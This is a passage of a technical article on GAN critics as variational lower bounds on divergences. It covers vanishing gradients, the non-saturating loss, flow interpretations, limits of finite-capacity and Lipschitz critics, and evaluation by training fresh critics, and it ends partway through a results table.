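In the letter example, suppose we simulate one gradient step of size 1 on the critic's log-odds for each letter. In the first generator step of the table, emitting only B scored −0.056. After the simulated critic step, it scores 0.024, and the generator now gets the lowest score by emitting A with probability about 0.37. This still overshoots 0.5, but the generator no longer collapses to emitting only B. With a fully trained critic, the score would be lowest when the probability of emitting A is exactly 0.5.

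If the critic is optimal, ∂L/∂T is zero and the extra term disappears, which agrees with Shannon's result. Unrolling therefore matters when the critic is not yet optimal or the generator takes large steps. It requires k additional critic steps for every generator update.

### When a perfect critic gives no gradient

All of this suggests training the critic as thoroughly as possible before each generator step. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why this often fails. A fully trained critic supplies the gradient of the true divergence, but for JS that gradient can be zero for any generator likely to arise in training.

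Suppose the data always have the value 0 and the generator always outputs the number θ. If θ is not 0, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so their JS divergence is log 2, whether θ is 5 or 0.001. Moving θ from 5 to 4 brings the generator's output closer to the data without changing the divergence.

Image generators similarly turn a small amount of noise into a large output. Shannon cites one with 512 noise dimensions and about 3 million output dimensions. The possible outputs form a surface that has no volume in the space of all pictures, just as a curve has no volume in a room. Arjovsky and Bottou assume that real pictures also lie on such a surface. Two of these surfaces almost never coincide over a stretch, and the places where they merely cross have probability zero under both distributions. JS is then log 2 and KL is infinite in both directions, even if the surfaces are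 very close together.

Shannon doubts that real pictures lie exactly on such a surface, since sensor noise alone makes almost any picture possible. But the problem arises even if only the generator's pictures lie on one. A powerful critic can then output "fake" in a very thin region around the generator's surface without learning anything about the data. The generator can move its surface out of that region by changing details too small for a person to see.

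Under these conditions, Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect critic exists whose output is constant around almost every real and generated sample. A constant output has zero gradient, so it gives the generator no direction to move. They also show that the gradient shrinks gradually as the critic approaches a perfect one. If the critic's outputs and slopes are within ε of a perfect critic's, the gradient of the original loss is smaller than Mε/(1−ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's output depends on its parameters.

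To see the trade-off in the single-number example, let the generator output 1 while the data are at 0, and let the critic be D(x) = σ(k(½ − x)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The number k sets how sharply the critic switches from "real" to "fake" at x = ½.

| Sharpness k | Bound on JS | Slope of log(1−D) at the generator's output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.566 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.686 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.693 | 0.0009 |
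| 50 | 0.693 | 0.0000000007 |

The true Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.693. As the bound becomes tight, the gradient that would move the generator toward the data disappears. Only critics whose bound is noticeably loose provide a useful training signal.

Arjovsky and Bottou checked this on a convolutional image GAN. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new critic from scratch. The new critic separated real from generated pictures perfectly, sometimes within 50 updates, even when the generated pictures looked very good. As the critic trained for 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude. So anyone using the original loss has to train the critic long enough to avoid a wrong gradient but stop before the gradient almost vanishes.

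In the two-bit example, the loose bound didn't reflect a fault in the generator, but here a loose bound from a smooth critic gives the generator a useful direction to move in. No theorem guarantees that an imperfect critic's slope points toward the data, so such a critic may not help.

### The loss that most GANs use instead

Goodfellow and colleagues knew that the original loss stalls when the critic is confident. They proposed that the generator minimize −log D instead of log(1−D), while the critic's training stays the same. This non-saturating loss became the common choice. In the single-number example, its slope is 3.5 at k = 4 and 50 at k = 50, so a sharper critic gives a larger gradient.

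With this change, the generator no longer minimizes the bound that the critic maximizes. Arjovsky and Bottou worked out what it does instead. One can write

$$-\log D=-\log\frac{D}{1-D}-\log(1-D).$$

For the best critic, D/(1−D) is the density ratio p/q. Averaged over the generator's samples with the critic fixed, the first term has the gradient of KL(Q‖P) and the second has the gradient of −2·JS(P,Q). The update therefore follows the gradient of

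$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)-2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q).$$

The difference equals 2·KL(M‖P), where M is the equal mixture of P and Q, so it is never negative and is zero only when the generator matches the data. This holds despite the minus sign, which Arjovsky and Bottou remark looks like a fault because it pushes the distributions apart. Shannon lists the same quantity, scaled by a further factor of two, among the f-divergences. In Shannon's bound for it, the part that depends on the generator is −2·log D plus a constant. The non-saturating loss therefore comes from a lower bound on a different divergence from the one the critic estimates.

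This divergence penalizes a generator far more for producing what is absent from the data than for omitting what is present. If the data are half A and half B, the divergence is 0.262 nats for a generator that emits only A, but infinite for one that occasionally emits a letter absent from the data. Arjovsky and Bottou offer this asymmetry as an explanation for why GANs produce convincing pictures but leave out whole categories of them. The asymmetry is thus a possible cause of mode collapse, in addition to cycling, and it would remain even if the critic were always optimal.

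The non-saturating loss has its own instability. Arjovsky and Bottou model the critic's errors near a perfect critic as random noise, with independent noise in its output and its slope. The gradient is then a ratio of two noisy quantities and follows a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite. They concede that the independence assumption is too strong, but in their experiment the gradients grew quickly and became noisier as a new critic trained, except when the GAN had already converged. Following these gradients lowered the quality of the pictures.

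Jolicoeur-Martineau compared the two losses on small colour photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated pictures. In a single short run of each, the original loss scored 90.46 and the non-saturating loss 57.66, where lower is better. On a two-dimensional spiral of points, the original loss did as well as the non-saturating one, based on the median of five runs. That fits the saturation explanation, because a generator can easily overlap the data in two dimensions.

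The critic and generator can use different bounds, because the best critic for every f-divergence contains the same density ratio. Shannon suggests training the critic with the JS objective and the generator with the KL(Q‖P) objective. Training the critic on the KL(Q‖P) bound can produce very large updates when the critic mistakes a real sample for a fake, and the JS objective avoids this. Shannon proposes the combination on theoretical grounds and does not test it.

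### The critic as a direction of flow

Yi, Zhu and Liu (2023), in *MonoFlow*, propose that the critic's role is to provide a direction in which to move each generated sample. The value of the critic's score may then not matter, if the generator can use a different loss from the critic. The log-odds d estimate log(p/q), which is high where the data are denser than the generated samples. Moving each sample uphill on this quantity carries it toward regions where the generator produces too few samples.

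Write r for the density ratio p/q. In their scheme, a sample x moves according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\nabla_x\,h(\log r(x)),$$

where h is any strictly increasing function, and r changes over time as the samples move. The rate at which KL(Q‖P) changes is then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[h'(\log r)\,|\nabla_x\log r|^2\big]\;\le\;0 .$$

An increasing h has a positive slope h′, so KL(Q‖P) falls until the ratio is the same everywhere. The choice of h affects only how fast each sample moves. The original loss corresponds to h′ = D and the non-saturating loss to h′ = 1 − D.

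Let the data follow a bell curve centered at 0 with standard deviation 1, and let the generator produce the same curve centered at 10. JS is within about a millionth of its maximum, so it barely changes when the generator's curve shifts slightly. But the log ratio is 50 − 10x, which has a slope of −10 everywhere and so rises toward the data. For a typical sample at x = 10, the critic's output D is about 2 × 10⁻²². The original loss multiplies the slope by D, so the sample hardly moves, while the non-saturating loss multiplies it by nearly 1.

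This predicts that many other increasing functions should also work, and Yi and colleagues tried several. Generators trained on d or on its inverse hyperbolic sine learned to produce faces. On handwritten digits, the generator failed completely with the original loss, but it began to produce plausible digits when they replaced σ(d) with σ(d + C) in its loss, using C = 3 or C = 5. For a sample with d = −5, these constants multiply the speed by 18 and 75 respectively. They judged the pictures by eye, but the contrast is clear enough.

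The flow reading may also explain a puzzle in Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments. She tested losses that push the critic's output on each generated sample toward 1/2, the value at which the critic can't tell real from fake. For an optimal critic these losses are divergences, in that they are zero only at a perfect match. On the photographs they did about as well as the usual losses. On the spiral, they did badly. Distance from 1/2 isn't an increasing function of the density ratio, and in some cases it gives the wrong direction. With data that are half A and half B and a generator that emits A with probability 0.6, the critic's outputs are 0.455 and 0.556. The output for B is further from 1/2, so minimizing that distance makes the generator emit even more As. On photographs, the critic probably rates nearly all generated samples below 1/2, where the loss does point the right way. (Jolicoeur-Martineau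 suspects instead that these losses take steps too weak to keep the critic from dominating.)

Yi and colleagues go further and argue that GAN training differs fundamentally from minimizing a divergence. As evidence, they inserted a frozen density ratio into E_Q[f(r)] and trained a generator to minimize the result on two-dimensional Gaussians. This worked for KL(Q‖P) but failed for KL(P‖Q), JS and two other divergences. All of them worked when the ratio could change with the generator's parameters.

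But the experiment doesn't test the variational bound. In the first letter example, the density ratios are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B. For KL(P‖Q), the inserted formula assigns r log r to each letter, which is 0.75 for A and −0.37 for B, so minimizing it moves the generator toward B and away from the data. The bound assigns −r, which is −1.6 for A and −0.4 for B, so minimizing it moves the generator toward A. By Shannon's result, the bound's gradient with the critic frozen is correct if the critic is optimal. Yi and colleagues' own theory supports this, since they prove that for every increasing h there is an f-divergence whose steepest descent gives the same flow. The two readings therefore describe the same motion when the steps are small and the critic is accurate.

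The two pictures differ in how the score is interpreted. If the critic supplies a direction, it is not a problem for the score to be negative after a generator step or for the generator loss to bound nothing. But the critic must be updated as the generator changes, because a frozen critic fails in the flow picture too. For example, with data centered at 0 and a generator centered at 1, the log ratio is ½ − x. Samples that keep following this slope pass through the data and continue left forever.

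The theory also assumes that every sample can move freely, whereas a change to the generator's network moves many samples at once. It requires a finite density ratio, which doesn't exist for distributions that share no outcomes. For such distributions, the direction of movement depends on how the critic interpolates between them. Yi and colleagues do not study how fast the flow converges, and their framework excludes GANs based on Wasserstein distances.

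### Limiting how far the generator moves

Caucheteux, Bonet and Korba (2026), in *A Unifying View of Variational Generative Wasserstein Flows*, connect the two readings through the length of the generator's steps. They divide training into stages. In each stage, the generator G minimizes the divergence plus a penalty for moving its outputs away from G_old, the generator at the end of the previous stage:

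$$\min_G\;D(P\,\|\,Q_G)+\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G(z)-G_{\text{old}}(z)\|^2\big].$$

A critic estimates the divergence, so each stage is a minimax problem. Under mild assumptions, the ideal version of this scheme follows the continuous flow when it runs many stages with a very small τ. With an infinite τ, the penalty disappears and the scheme becomes ordinary f-GAN training. Caucheteux and colleagues also prove that several methods published separately since 2021 are versions of this scheme.

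With data centered at 0, a generator centered at 1 and the critic frozen at ½ − x, the penalty makes the generator stop after moving left by exactly τ, if its loss is the negative of the critic's output. With τ = 1 the generator's center matches the data's, and with τ = 100 it ends up at −99. The penalty therefore limits the overshoot only if τ is chosen well.

Caucheteux and colleagues measured the effect on small colour photographs, with three runs per setting and the same total number of generator updates. They compared penalties with τ = 0.01, 1 and 100 against training without a penalty. The smallest value often made training slow or unstable, and the largest tended to do worse, as the objective approached ordinary GAN training. With a suitable τ, results improved moderately but consistently for the f-divergences, and more for the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance outside the f-divergence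 family, where FID fell by up to 20 points. The penalty added about 9% to the computation.

Within this scheme, the Donsker–Varadhan bound on KL gave FID scores similar to or better than those from Nguyen and colleagues' looser bound across three network architectures. This is some evidence that a tighter bound helps when a generator minimizes it. In the encoder experiments, where training maximized the bound, the tighter bound gave worse features.

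The penalty helped f-divergence GANs less than one would expect if overshooting were their main problem. It limits how far the generator moves in a stage, but the critic still has to be good. Caucheteux and colleagues report that training remained unstable for every divergence when they did not regularize the critic enough.

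## What a limited critic cannot detect

If the critic's class doesn't contain the ideal critic, neither longer training nor more data can close the gap between the lower bound and the divergence.

### Generators with few distinct outputs

For example, suppose the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the generator emits only the ten values 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, each equally often. Suppose also that the critic can only choose a threshold and output one number below it and another above it. For any threshold, the shares of data and generated samples below it differ by at most 0.05. The best such critic gives a bound on JS of 0.018 nats. The true JS is 0.693, its maximum, because a data point almost never equals one of the ten values. With a hundred evenly spaced values, the bound drops to 0.002, but the true JS stays the same.

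Arora and colleagues proved that every critic of limited size has this weakness. Let 𝓕 be the functions with values between 0 and 1 that a critic with p parameters can represent, and let φ be a concave, increasing function. They study the quantity

$$d_{\mathcal F,\varphi}(P,Q)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi(D(x))]+\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi(1-D(x))]-2\varphi(1/2).$$

If φ is the logarithm and 𝓕 contains every function, this quantity is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If φ(t) = t and 𝓕 is a set of neural networks, it is the neural net distance, which is the largest difference that any critic in 𝓕 can achieve between its average outputs on the two distributions.

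Now draw m points from the data, and let the generator emit only those points, each equally often. The theorem states that d(P,Q) is then at most ε, with high probability, once

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(LL_\varphi\,p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here φ takes values between −Δ and Δ, L limits how fast the critic's output changes with its parameters, L_φ limits how fast φ changes with its input, and c is an unspecified constant. Ignoring the logarithm and the constants, about p/ε² distinct outputs are enough.

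For one fixed critic, the average over m sampled points differs from the exact average by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2·exp(−ε²m/2Δ²). There are infinitely many critics, but a small change in a critic's parameters barely changes its output, so it is enough to check the critics on a fine grid over the p-dimensional parameter space. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about p·log(p/ε), and the failure probabilities add up to a small total once ε²m exceeds that logarithm by a constant factor. The m points then give nearly the right average for every critic on the grid, and therefore for every critic in the class.

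Giving the critic more data doesn't help. The theorem compares the m points with the exact data distribution, so it already covers a critic with unlimited data. Only a larger critic could tell the two apart.

With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10⁸ outputs, far more than the roughly 200,000 pictures in the face dataset that Arora and colleagues used. The theorem therefore shows only that some generator with finitely many outputs would pass, not that a generator could pass by copying a typical training set.

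They also asked whether a generator can be expected to reach such a low score. If a generator network can produce almost any single picture, then an infinite mixture of such networks, one for each real picture, reproduces the data, and a critic can do no better than output 1/2 everywhere. By the same counting argument, drawing about p/ε² networks at random from this mixture and using them equally often is nearly as good. This finite mixture and a critic that always outputs 1/2 form an approximate equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by changing its choice.

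One can also combine the mixture into a single network that is one layer deeper and has roughly p² parameters. It runs all the component networks and uses one extra random number to switch off all but one of them. So the minimax problem has an approximate solution for networks of moderate size, whatever the data. But each component in this construction produces essentially one picture. The critic can therefore fail to beat 1/2, which GAN users take as a sign of success, even when the generator has only about p/ε² outputs.

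Arora and colleagues tried small mixtures of five generators and five critics. On small colour photographs, the Inception Score, which is higher for recognizable and varied pictures, rose from 7.16 to 7.72. A single model with about as many parameters reached 7.34, and real photographs score 11.24. Five is far below p/ε², so the result shows a practical gain but does not test the theorem.

### Generators that pass every practical critic

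*Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) argues that making the critic much larger than the generator doesn't help either, even though the generator would then be too small to store a list of p/ε² pictures, where p is the number of parameters in the critic. The argument depends on a standard assumption in cryptography.

Chen and colleagues measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which METRA's objective is based on. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It also equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the average output of a critic with a slope of at most 1 (a 1-Lipschitz critic). A network with one hidden layer can approximate any such critic if it is exponentially large, so a low score against critics of that size would imply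 a small Wasserstein distance. Chen and colleagues ask what happens if the critic's size, depth and slope grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, as they must in practice.

Their construction starts from a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string of bits, the seed, into a longer string. The longer string is not truly random, but no efficient program can tell that it isn't. A pseudorandom generator is local if each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. Goldreich proposed a candidate that picks five seed bits at random for each output bit, once and for all, and combines them as

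$$x_1\oplus x_2\oplus x_3\oplus(x_4\wedge x_5),$$

where ⊕ is addition without carrying and ∧ is "and". If the five seed bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the output bit is 1.

Suppose the seed has 50 bits and the output has 200. There are then at most 2⁵⁰ outputs among 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. A uniformly random string is an output with probability at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰, so the JS divergence between the output distribution and the uniform distribution is log 2 to more than 40 decimal places. The Wasserstein distance is also large, because almost every string has to move at least as far as the nearest output. An ideal critic would look up each string in the list of outputs, but the list has about 10¹⁵ entries and doubles with every extra seed bit. The security assumption is that no polynomial-size circuit can do substantially better than guessing.

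Three further steps turn this into a statement about neural networks:

1. A small network of fixed size computes each output bit, because the bit depends on only five inputs.
2. Blocks of output bits serve as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1. A second network then maps these numbers to the target distribution.
3. A steep ramp turns ordinary Gaussian noise into seed bits. It outputs −1 for almost all negative noise values and 1 for almost all positive ones.

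The result is a generator of constant depth and polynomial size. If a polynomial-size Lipschitz critic could distinguish its samples from the target, one could threshold the critic's output and convert the result into a circuit that breaks the pseudorandom generator. So, under the assumption, every such critic's advantage shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial, while the generator's Wasserstein distance from the target stays above a fixed constant. The target can be any distribution that another constant-depth network produces from uniform noise, as long as it isn't concentrated near 2^m points, where m is the number of seed bits, so the failure doesn't come from a target too complicated for the generator's architecture.

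Chen and colleagues tested the discrete version with 50 seed bits and 200 output bits. They trained critics with one, two, three and four hidden layers of 200 units to distinguish the outputs from uniform random strings. All four had a higher test loss than always outputting 1/2, so their lower bounds on JS were below 0, while the true JS is 0.693. This doesn't prove that no such critic can distinguish the two, since training might have missed one that does. The stronger evidence comes from cryptography, where several families of attack on Goldreich's candidate provably fail.

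Chen and colleagues also show that proving the theorem without its assumption would be extremely hard, even for much weaker critics. Proving that an explicit generator with only slightly more outputs than inputs passes all constant-depth critics of slightly more than linear size would settle a long-standing question about the power of circuits.

The minimizer's regret is at most the gap at the generator it chose. This construction makes that gap nearly as large as it can be for every critic that is feasible to train. But the bound describes the worst case, and Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary GAN training is unlikely to find such a generator. They suggest, as a direction for research, that gradient training may favour generators whose faults are easier to detect.

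### Critics matched to the generator

A critic only needs to detect the faults that the generator can have. In the two-bit example, a critic that receives only the first bit is enough if the generator's architecture guarantees a fair second bit. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018) turned this idea into a general condition in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*.

Let W_𝓕(P,Q) be the largest difference in average output that a critic in the class 𝓕 can achieve, and let W₁ be the Wasserstein distance. The critic class has restricted approximability for a family of generators if

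$$\gamma_L\big(W_1(P,Q)\big)\;\lesssim\;W_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)\;\lesssim\;\gamma_U\big(W_1(P,Q)\big)$$

for every Q in the family. The functions γ_L and γ_U are increasing and equal 0 at 0, and ≲ ignores constant factors. The right side says that the critic's score is a lower bound on the distance, up to such a factor. The left side is what a minimizer needs, since it turns a low score into a guarantee that the distance is small. If the distance is much smaller than the spacing between the varieties in the data, the generator must produce most of them.

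The simplest case is a family of bell curves with standard deviation 1 and different centers. The critics are the linear functions T(x) = vx with |v| ≤ 1, so the highest score is the distance between the two centers. For these curves that distance equals √(2·KL), so the score determines the divergence exactly, even though the critic has only one parameter. With centers at 0 and 3, for example, the score is 3 and the KL divergence is 4.5 nats.

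Bai and colleagues prove similar results for richer families. For Gaussians in d dimensions, critics that apply one linear function and replace negative values with zero are enough. Their score is at least a constant times W₁/√d when the Gaussians have the same spread in every direction. For exponential families, which include many standard distributions, linear combinations of the family's defining statistics are enough. For generators that are invertible neural networks, they design a critic with one more layer than the generator, whose score is at least of the order of W₁². The distribution of such a generator can have exponentially many separate peaks, and a low score then implies that most of them are present.

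These critics are also small enough to train on a reasonable number of samples, which grows polynomially with the dimension. The full Wasserstein distance is very hard to estimate. In high dimensions, two samples from the same Gaussian are far apart because each point in one sample is far from every point in the other. Arora and colleagues show that the Wasserstein distance between the two samples is at least 1.1, although the true distance is 0 and the Gaussian's typical radius is 1.

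The guarantee requires the data to belong to the generator's family, which Bai and colleagues assume in most of their results. Suppose the data form two bell curves, centered at −3 and 3, and the generator can produce only one. The linear critic gives a score of 0 to a generator centered at 0 because its average matches the data's, even though most of that generator's samples lie where there are almost no data. A framework exists for data outside the family, but it requires designing a critic class that satisfies the condition there.

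Natural images probably violate the assumption that an invertible network could generate the data. Bai and colleagues cite experiments in which GAN training made the KL divergence from real data extremely large. By their theorem, a successfully trained GAN would have a small KL divergence if the assumption held, so they conclude that it does not. They extend the theory to generators that map different inputs to different outputs but cover only a thin surface, and obtain guarantees for the Wasserstein distance in that case. The generator that Chen and colleagues built falls outside this extension too, because its ramp maps most noise values to the same two numbers.

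On synthetic data, a fully trained critic's score correlated well with the KL or Wasserstein distance. Bai and colleagues conjecture that missing diversity in real GANs comes from poor optimization rather than a limit on what the critic could detect. The synthetic experiments are consistent with that, but they used critics designed to match the generators, so they don't show which cause dominates in ordinary image GANs.

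Knowledge of the data can also guide the choice of critic. Birmpa and Hall (2026), in *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling*, consider data with a known Bayesian network, a graph that shows which variables depend directly on which others. They train a small critic for each variable and its parents in the graph, instead of one critic for all the variables. In their experiments, this approach was more stable and recovered the structure of the data better than a single critic.

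Earlier results justified such local critics for unrestricted divergences when data and generator share the same graph. Without a shared graph, local critics can miss differences between the two. If the data are two independent fair bits, their graph has no connections and each critic receives one bit. If a generator copies its first bit into the second, neither critic can distinguish its output from the data, although the true JS is 0.216. Birmpa and Hall drop the shared-graph condition and extend the theory to critics restricted to a class. Their inequality compares the lowest value the single-critic objective can reach with the lowest value for the local critics. It doesn't compare the two objectives at each generator, so by itself it doesn't rule out the generator that copies its bit.

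### The restricted bound as an objective

So far, the restricted score has been an imperfect estimate of a divergence. One can instead treat it as the quantity to minimize. For a critic class Γ, define

$$D_\Gamma(P,Q)=\sup_{T\in\Gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_P[T]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f^*(T)].$$

If training finds the best critic in Γ, the score equals D_Γ, so a generator that lowers the score lowers D_Γ by the same amount. The objection to minimizing a lower bound then no longer applies, and the remaining question is whether D_Γ measures what the designer cares about.

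Huang, Berard and colleagues (2017) argue for this view in full in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*. They acknowledge that a restricted critic's score can be seen as a lower bound on the JS divergence or the Wasserstein distance, but they consider such scores "actually *much better* objectives" than the unrestricted quantities.

Part of their argument is that the restricted score takes about p/ε² samples to estimate, while the unrestricted Wasserstein distance in d dimensions takes about 1/ε^(d+1). For ε = 0.1, p = 1 million parameters and pictures of 784 pixels, these formulas give 10⁸ and 10⁷⁸⁵. The JS divergence between samples from continuous distributions stays at log 2, so a generator would learn nothing from it until it copied training pictures. The same result makes the restricted score measurable and lets a generator with p/ε² outputs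 pass. If a critic class is small enough for m samples to represent the data, a generator that emits only those m samples must get a low score.

Huang and colleagues also argue that a weaker objective can be easier to learn from. They draw on results about structured prediction, where a program predicts a whole sequence rather than a single label. A strict loss counts any mistake as a complete failure, while the Hamming loss measures the share of the sequence that is wrong. For a string of 20 bits, learning under the strict loss takes, in the worst case, a number of examples proportional to 2²⁰, about a million. Under the Hamming loss, the number is proportional to 20, given some conditions on the predictor. JS resembles the strict loss when two distributions don't overlap, because it gives a near miss the same value as a distant one. This is an analogy, and Huang and colleagues say that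 extending the theorem to generative models isn't straightforward.

The designer can use the critic's architecture to choose which differences count. A convolutional critic may be insensitive to small deformations of a picture but still detect blur, which is useful when people will look at the generated pictures. A KL divergence doesn't allow this choice, and it can be misleading because some models assign high probability to real pictures but still generate poor ones.

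Huang and colleagues proposed two tasks to test these ideas. The first is to generate 512-by-512-pixel images of handwritten eights after training on 1,585 examples, and the second is to generate pictures of five digits that add up to 25, a rule that can't be checked from any single pixel. A restricted objective did better than an unrestricted one on both tasks. They compared only one objective of each kind, so other differences between the two training methods could explain part of the result.

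Arora and colleagues suggest that if the human visual system resembles a network of moderate size, a low neural net distance is enough for pictures to look realistic to people, even if the generator hasn't learned the distribution. Chen and colleagues similarly ask whether closeness in Wasserstein distance is too strict a goal. If no efficient program can distinguish a generator's samples from the data, the difference can't harm any efficient use of the samples. Their pseudorandom construction meets this condition, but a generator that passes one particular critic may not. A critic scores one picture at a time, whereas a person who compares thousands of pictures can notice that some recur. Some empirical tests of diversity are based on this kind of comparison.

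### Critics with a limited slope

A critic can be restricted by the size of its network or by a limit on its slope, which METRA used for policies that maximize a distance. *(f,Γ)-Divergences* (2020), by Birrell and colleagues, gives a general theory of f-divergence bounds whose critic must come from a class Γ. It covers the restricted score D_Γ above, with a slightly different formula if Γ doesn't allow adding constants to a critic.

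Under suitable conditions on f and Γ,

$$0\;\le\;D_\Gamma(P,Q)\;\le\;\min\big\{D_f(P\,\|\,Q),\;W_\Gamma(P,Q)\big\},$$

where W_Γ is the largest value of E_P[T] − E_Q[T] for a critic in Γ. Quantities like W_Γ are called integral probability metrics, and the Wasserstein distance is one of them. The restricted score can't exceed D_f, because searching fewer critics can't give a higher maximum. It can't exceed W_Γ because f\*(t) is at least t for every t. To see this, set u = 1 in the definition of f\*, which gives f\*(t) ≥ t − f(1) = t. The second term of the bound therefore subtracts at least E_Q[T].

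For KL and critics with slope at most L, the restricted score approaches the KL divergence as L grows. As L shrinks, the score divided by L approaches the Wasserstein distance. The letter example shows both limits if we place A and B at a distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.3, because a probability of 0.3 has to move from one letter to the other.

| Slope limit L | Restricted KL score | L × Wasserstein distance | KL(P‖Q) |
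|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.03 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.15 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.30 | 0.193 |
| 1.39 or more | 0.193 | 0.42 or more | 0.193 |

The ideal critic's outputs for A and B differ by log 4, or about 1.39, so the limit has no effect once L reaches that value.

The slope limit is most useful when the distributions don't overlap. In the earlier example, the data are always 0 and the generator always outputs θ. The best KL critic with slope at most L outputs 1 at θ and 1 + L|θ| at 0, which gives a score of L|θ|. For JS, we can limit the slope of the critic's log-odds. With L = 1, the scores are as follows.

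| Generator's output θ | True JS | Restricted JS score | True KL | Restricted KL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.614 | infinite | 5 |
| 4 | 0.693 | 0.566 | infinite | 4 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.219 | infinite | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.025 | infinite | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the generator moves from 5 to 0.1, its output gets 50 times closer to the data, which is an improvement by any practical standard. The bound on JS falls by 0.589 while the true JS doesn't change, so the entire fall comes from a wider gap between the two. The objection to minimizing a lower bound is that the bound can fall in this way without reducing the divergence. Here, though, the true JS is the less useful measure, because the gap grows only when the bound reflects an improvement that the true JS does not.

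In *Lipschitz-Constrained Discriminators in Generative Modeling*, Pinto and Birmpa (2026) study how the best KL critic, not only its score, changes as the limit on its slope increases. This matters because the generator learns from the critic's slope. They give conditions under which the best restricted critic converges to the ideal KL critic, for example when the density ratio is bounded above and away from zero. They treat distributions without common outcomes separately, because an unrestricted KL critic then has no finite best output. In the single-number example, the output 1 + L|θ| at the data grows without bound as L increases.

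They split the error of a trained critic into two parts:

$$\hat T_L-T^*=(\hat T_L-T_L^*)+(T_L^*-T^*).$$

Here T̂_L is the critic that training finds from samples, T\*_L is the best critic with slope at most L, and T\* is the best critic with no slope limit. The gap between T̂_L and T\*_L comes from finite samples and imperfect training, and the gap between T\*_L and T\* comes from the slope limit. Pinto and Birmpa's theorems concern only the second gap, which vanishes under their conditions as L increases. A smaller L gives a smoother critic and may reduce the first gap. This suggests starting with a low L while the generator and data are far apart and raising it later, but Pinto and Birmpa say that proving such a schedule efficient requires further analysis.

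A slope limit alone doesn't make the score easy to estimate. The class of all 1-Lipschitz critics yields the Wasserstein distance, which takes an enormous number of samples to estimate. But this class has what Birmpa and Hall call the divergence property: the score is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A class of networks with p parameters needs far fewer samples, but its score can be almost zero for very different distributions. Practical critics are networks with both restrictions, so they are smooth and their scores can be estimated from samples, but a low score doesn't guarantee a small distance. The pseudorandom construction applies to exactly these critics.

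### Choosing what the critic may miss

Whether looseness is a fault depends on which differences the critic does not detect and what the samples are for. In the single-number example, the critic gives a low score to a generator whose output is 0.1 away from the data. For a generator of photographs, such a difference might be a faint shift in brightness, so the looseness is intended. In the example with ten values, the critic does not detect that the generator produces only those ten. That may be acceptable if someone needs a single convincing picture, but not if the samples will replace the data in a survey of rare cases.

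Designers have to choose the critic with the generator in mind. A critic may seem to miss only harmless differences when tested on typical faulty samples, but minimization can find unusual generators that nobody thought to test. Calling the restricted score an objective doesn't remove this risk, because designers rarely specify the critic class they want. They choose an architecture that trains well, and the differences it misses are mostly a by-product of that choice. Huang and colleagues' argument is strongest where the designer can state what the critic should ignore, such as small deformations of a digit. It is weaker for a large image critic when nobody has worked out which differences it misses.

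Maximizing a restricted score is less risky than minimizing it, because the score is still a lower bound on the unrestricted divergence. A generator with a restricted score of 0.01 is close to the data only in the respects that its critic class can measure.

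## Measurements of the divergence that remains after training

After a generator has been trained to lower its critic's score, researchers can't tell from that score alone how much divergence remains. They need a second measure that wasn't used to train the generator. Some build generators with a computable probability density and check how probable real data are under it. Others count duplicates among the generator's samples, or freeze the generator and train a new critic from scratch.

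A newly trained critic also gives only a lower bound. But the generator no longer changes, so nothing pushes this bound down, and its value on held-out samples is a floor under the remaining divergence D. Write L_old for the training critic's score and L_new for the new critic's. Since D is at least L_new,

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\text{old}}=D-L_{\text{old}}\;\ge\;L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{old}}.$$

If the old critic gives a lower bound of 0.05 nats and the new one gives 0.30, the old critic's bound is at least 0.25 nats below the true divergence. If both give 0.05, that may be the true divergence, or both critics may miss the same difference between the distributions.

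The new critic's architecture helps identify why the old critic missed the difference. If both critics have the same architecture, the old one could have represented the better function, so the problem lay in its training. It may have had too few updates or learned from an earlier version of the generator. If only a larger critic finds the difference, a limited critic class is the more likely cause, although larger networks can also be easier to train.

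The new critic can memorize its training samples. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a procedure that guards against this by splitting a held-out test set in two, training the new critic on one part, and computing the score from the other part and newly generated images.

### Image generators with a computable density

Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, built generators entirely from invertible layers so they could compute the exact density of any image. They trained the same architecture in three ways: by maximum likelihood, against a critic, and with both objectives combined. The table gives their results on small colour photographs. The first two columns give the average negative log-density of test photographs, in bits per dimension, where lower is better.

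| Training | Exact density | Density fitted to samples | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 7.82 | 2.92 |
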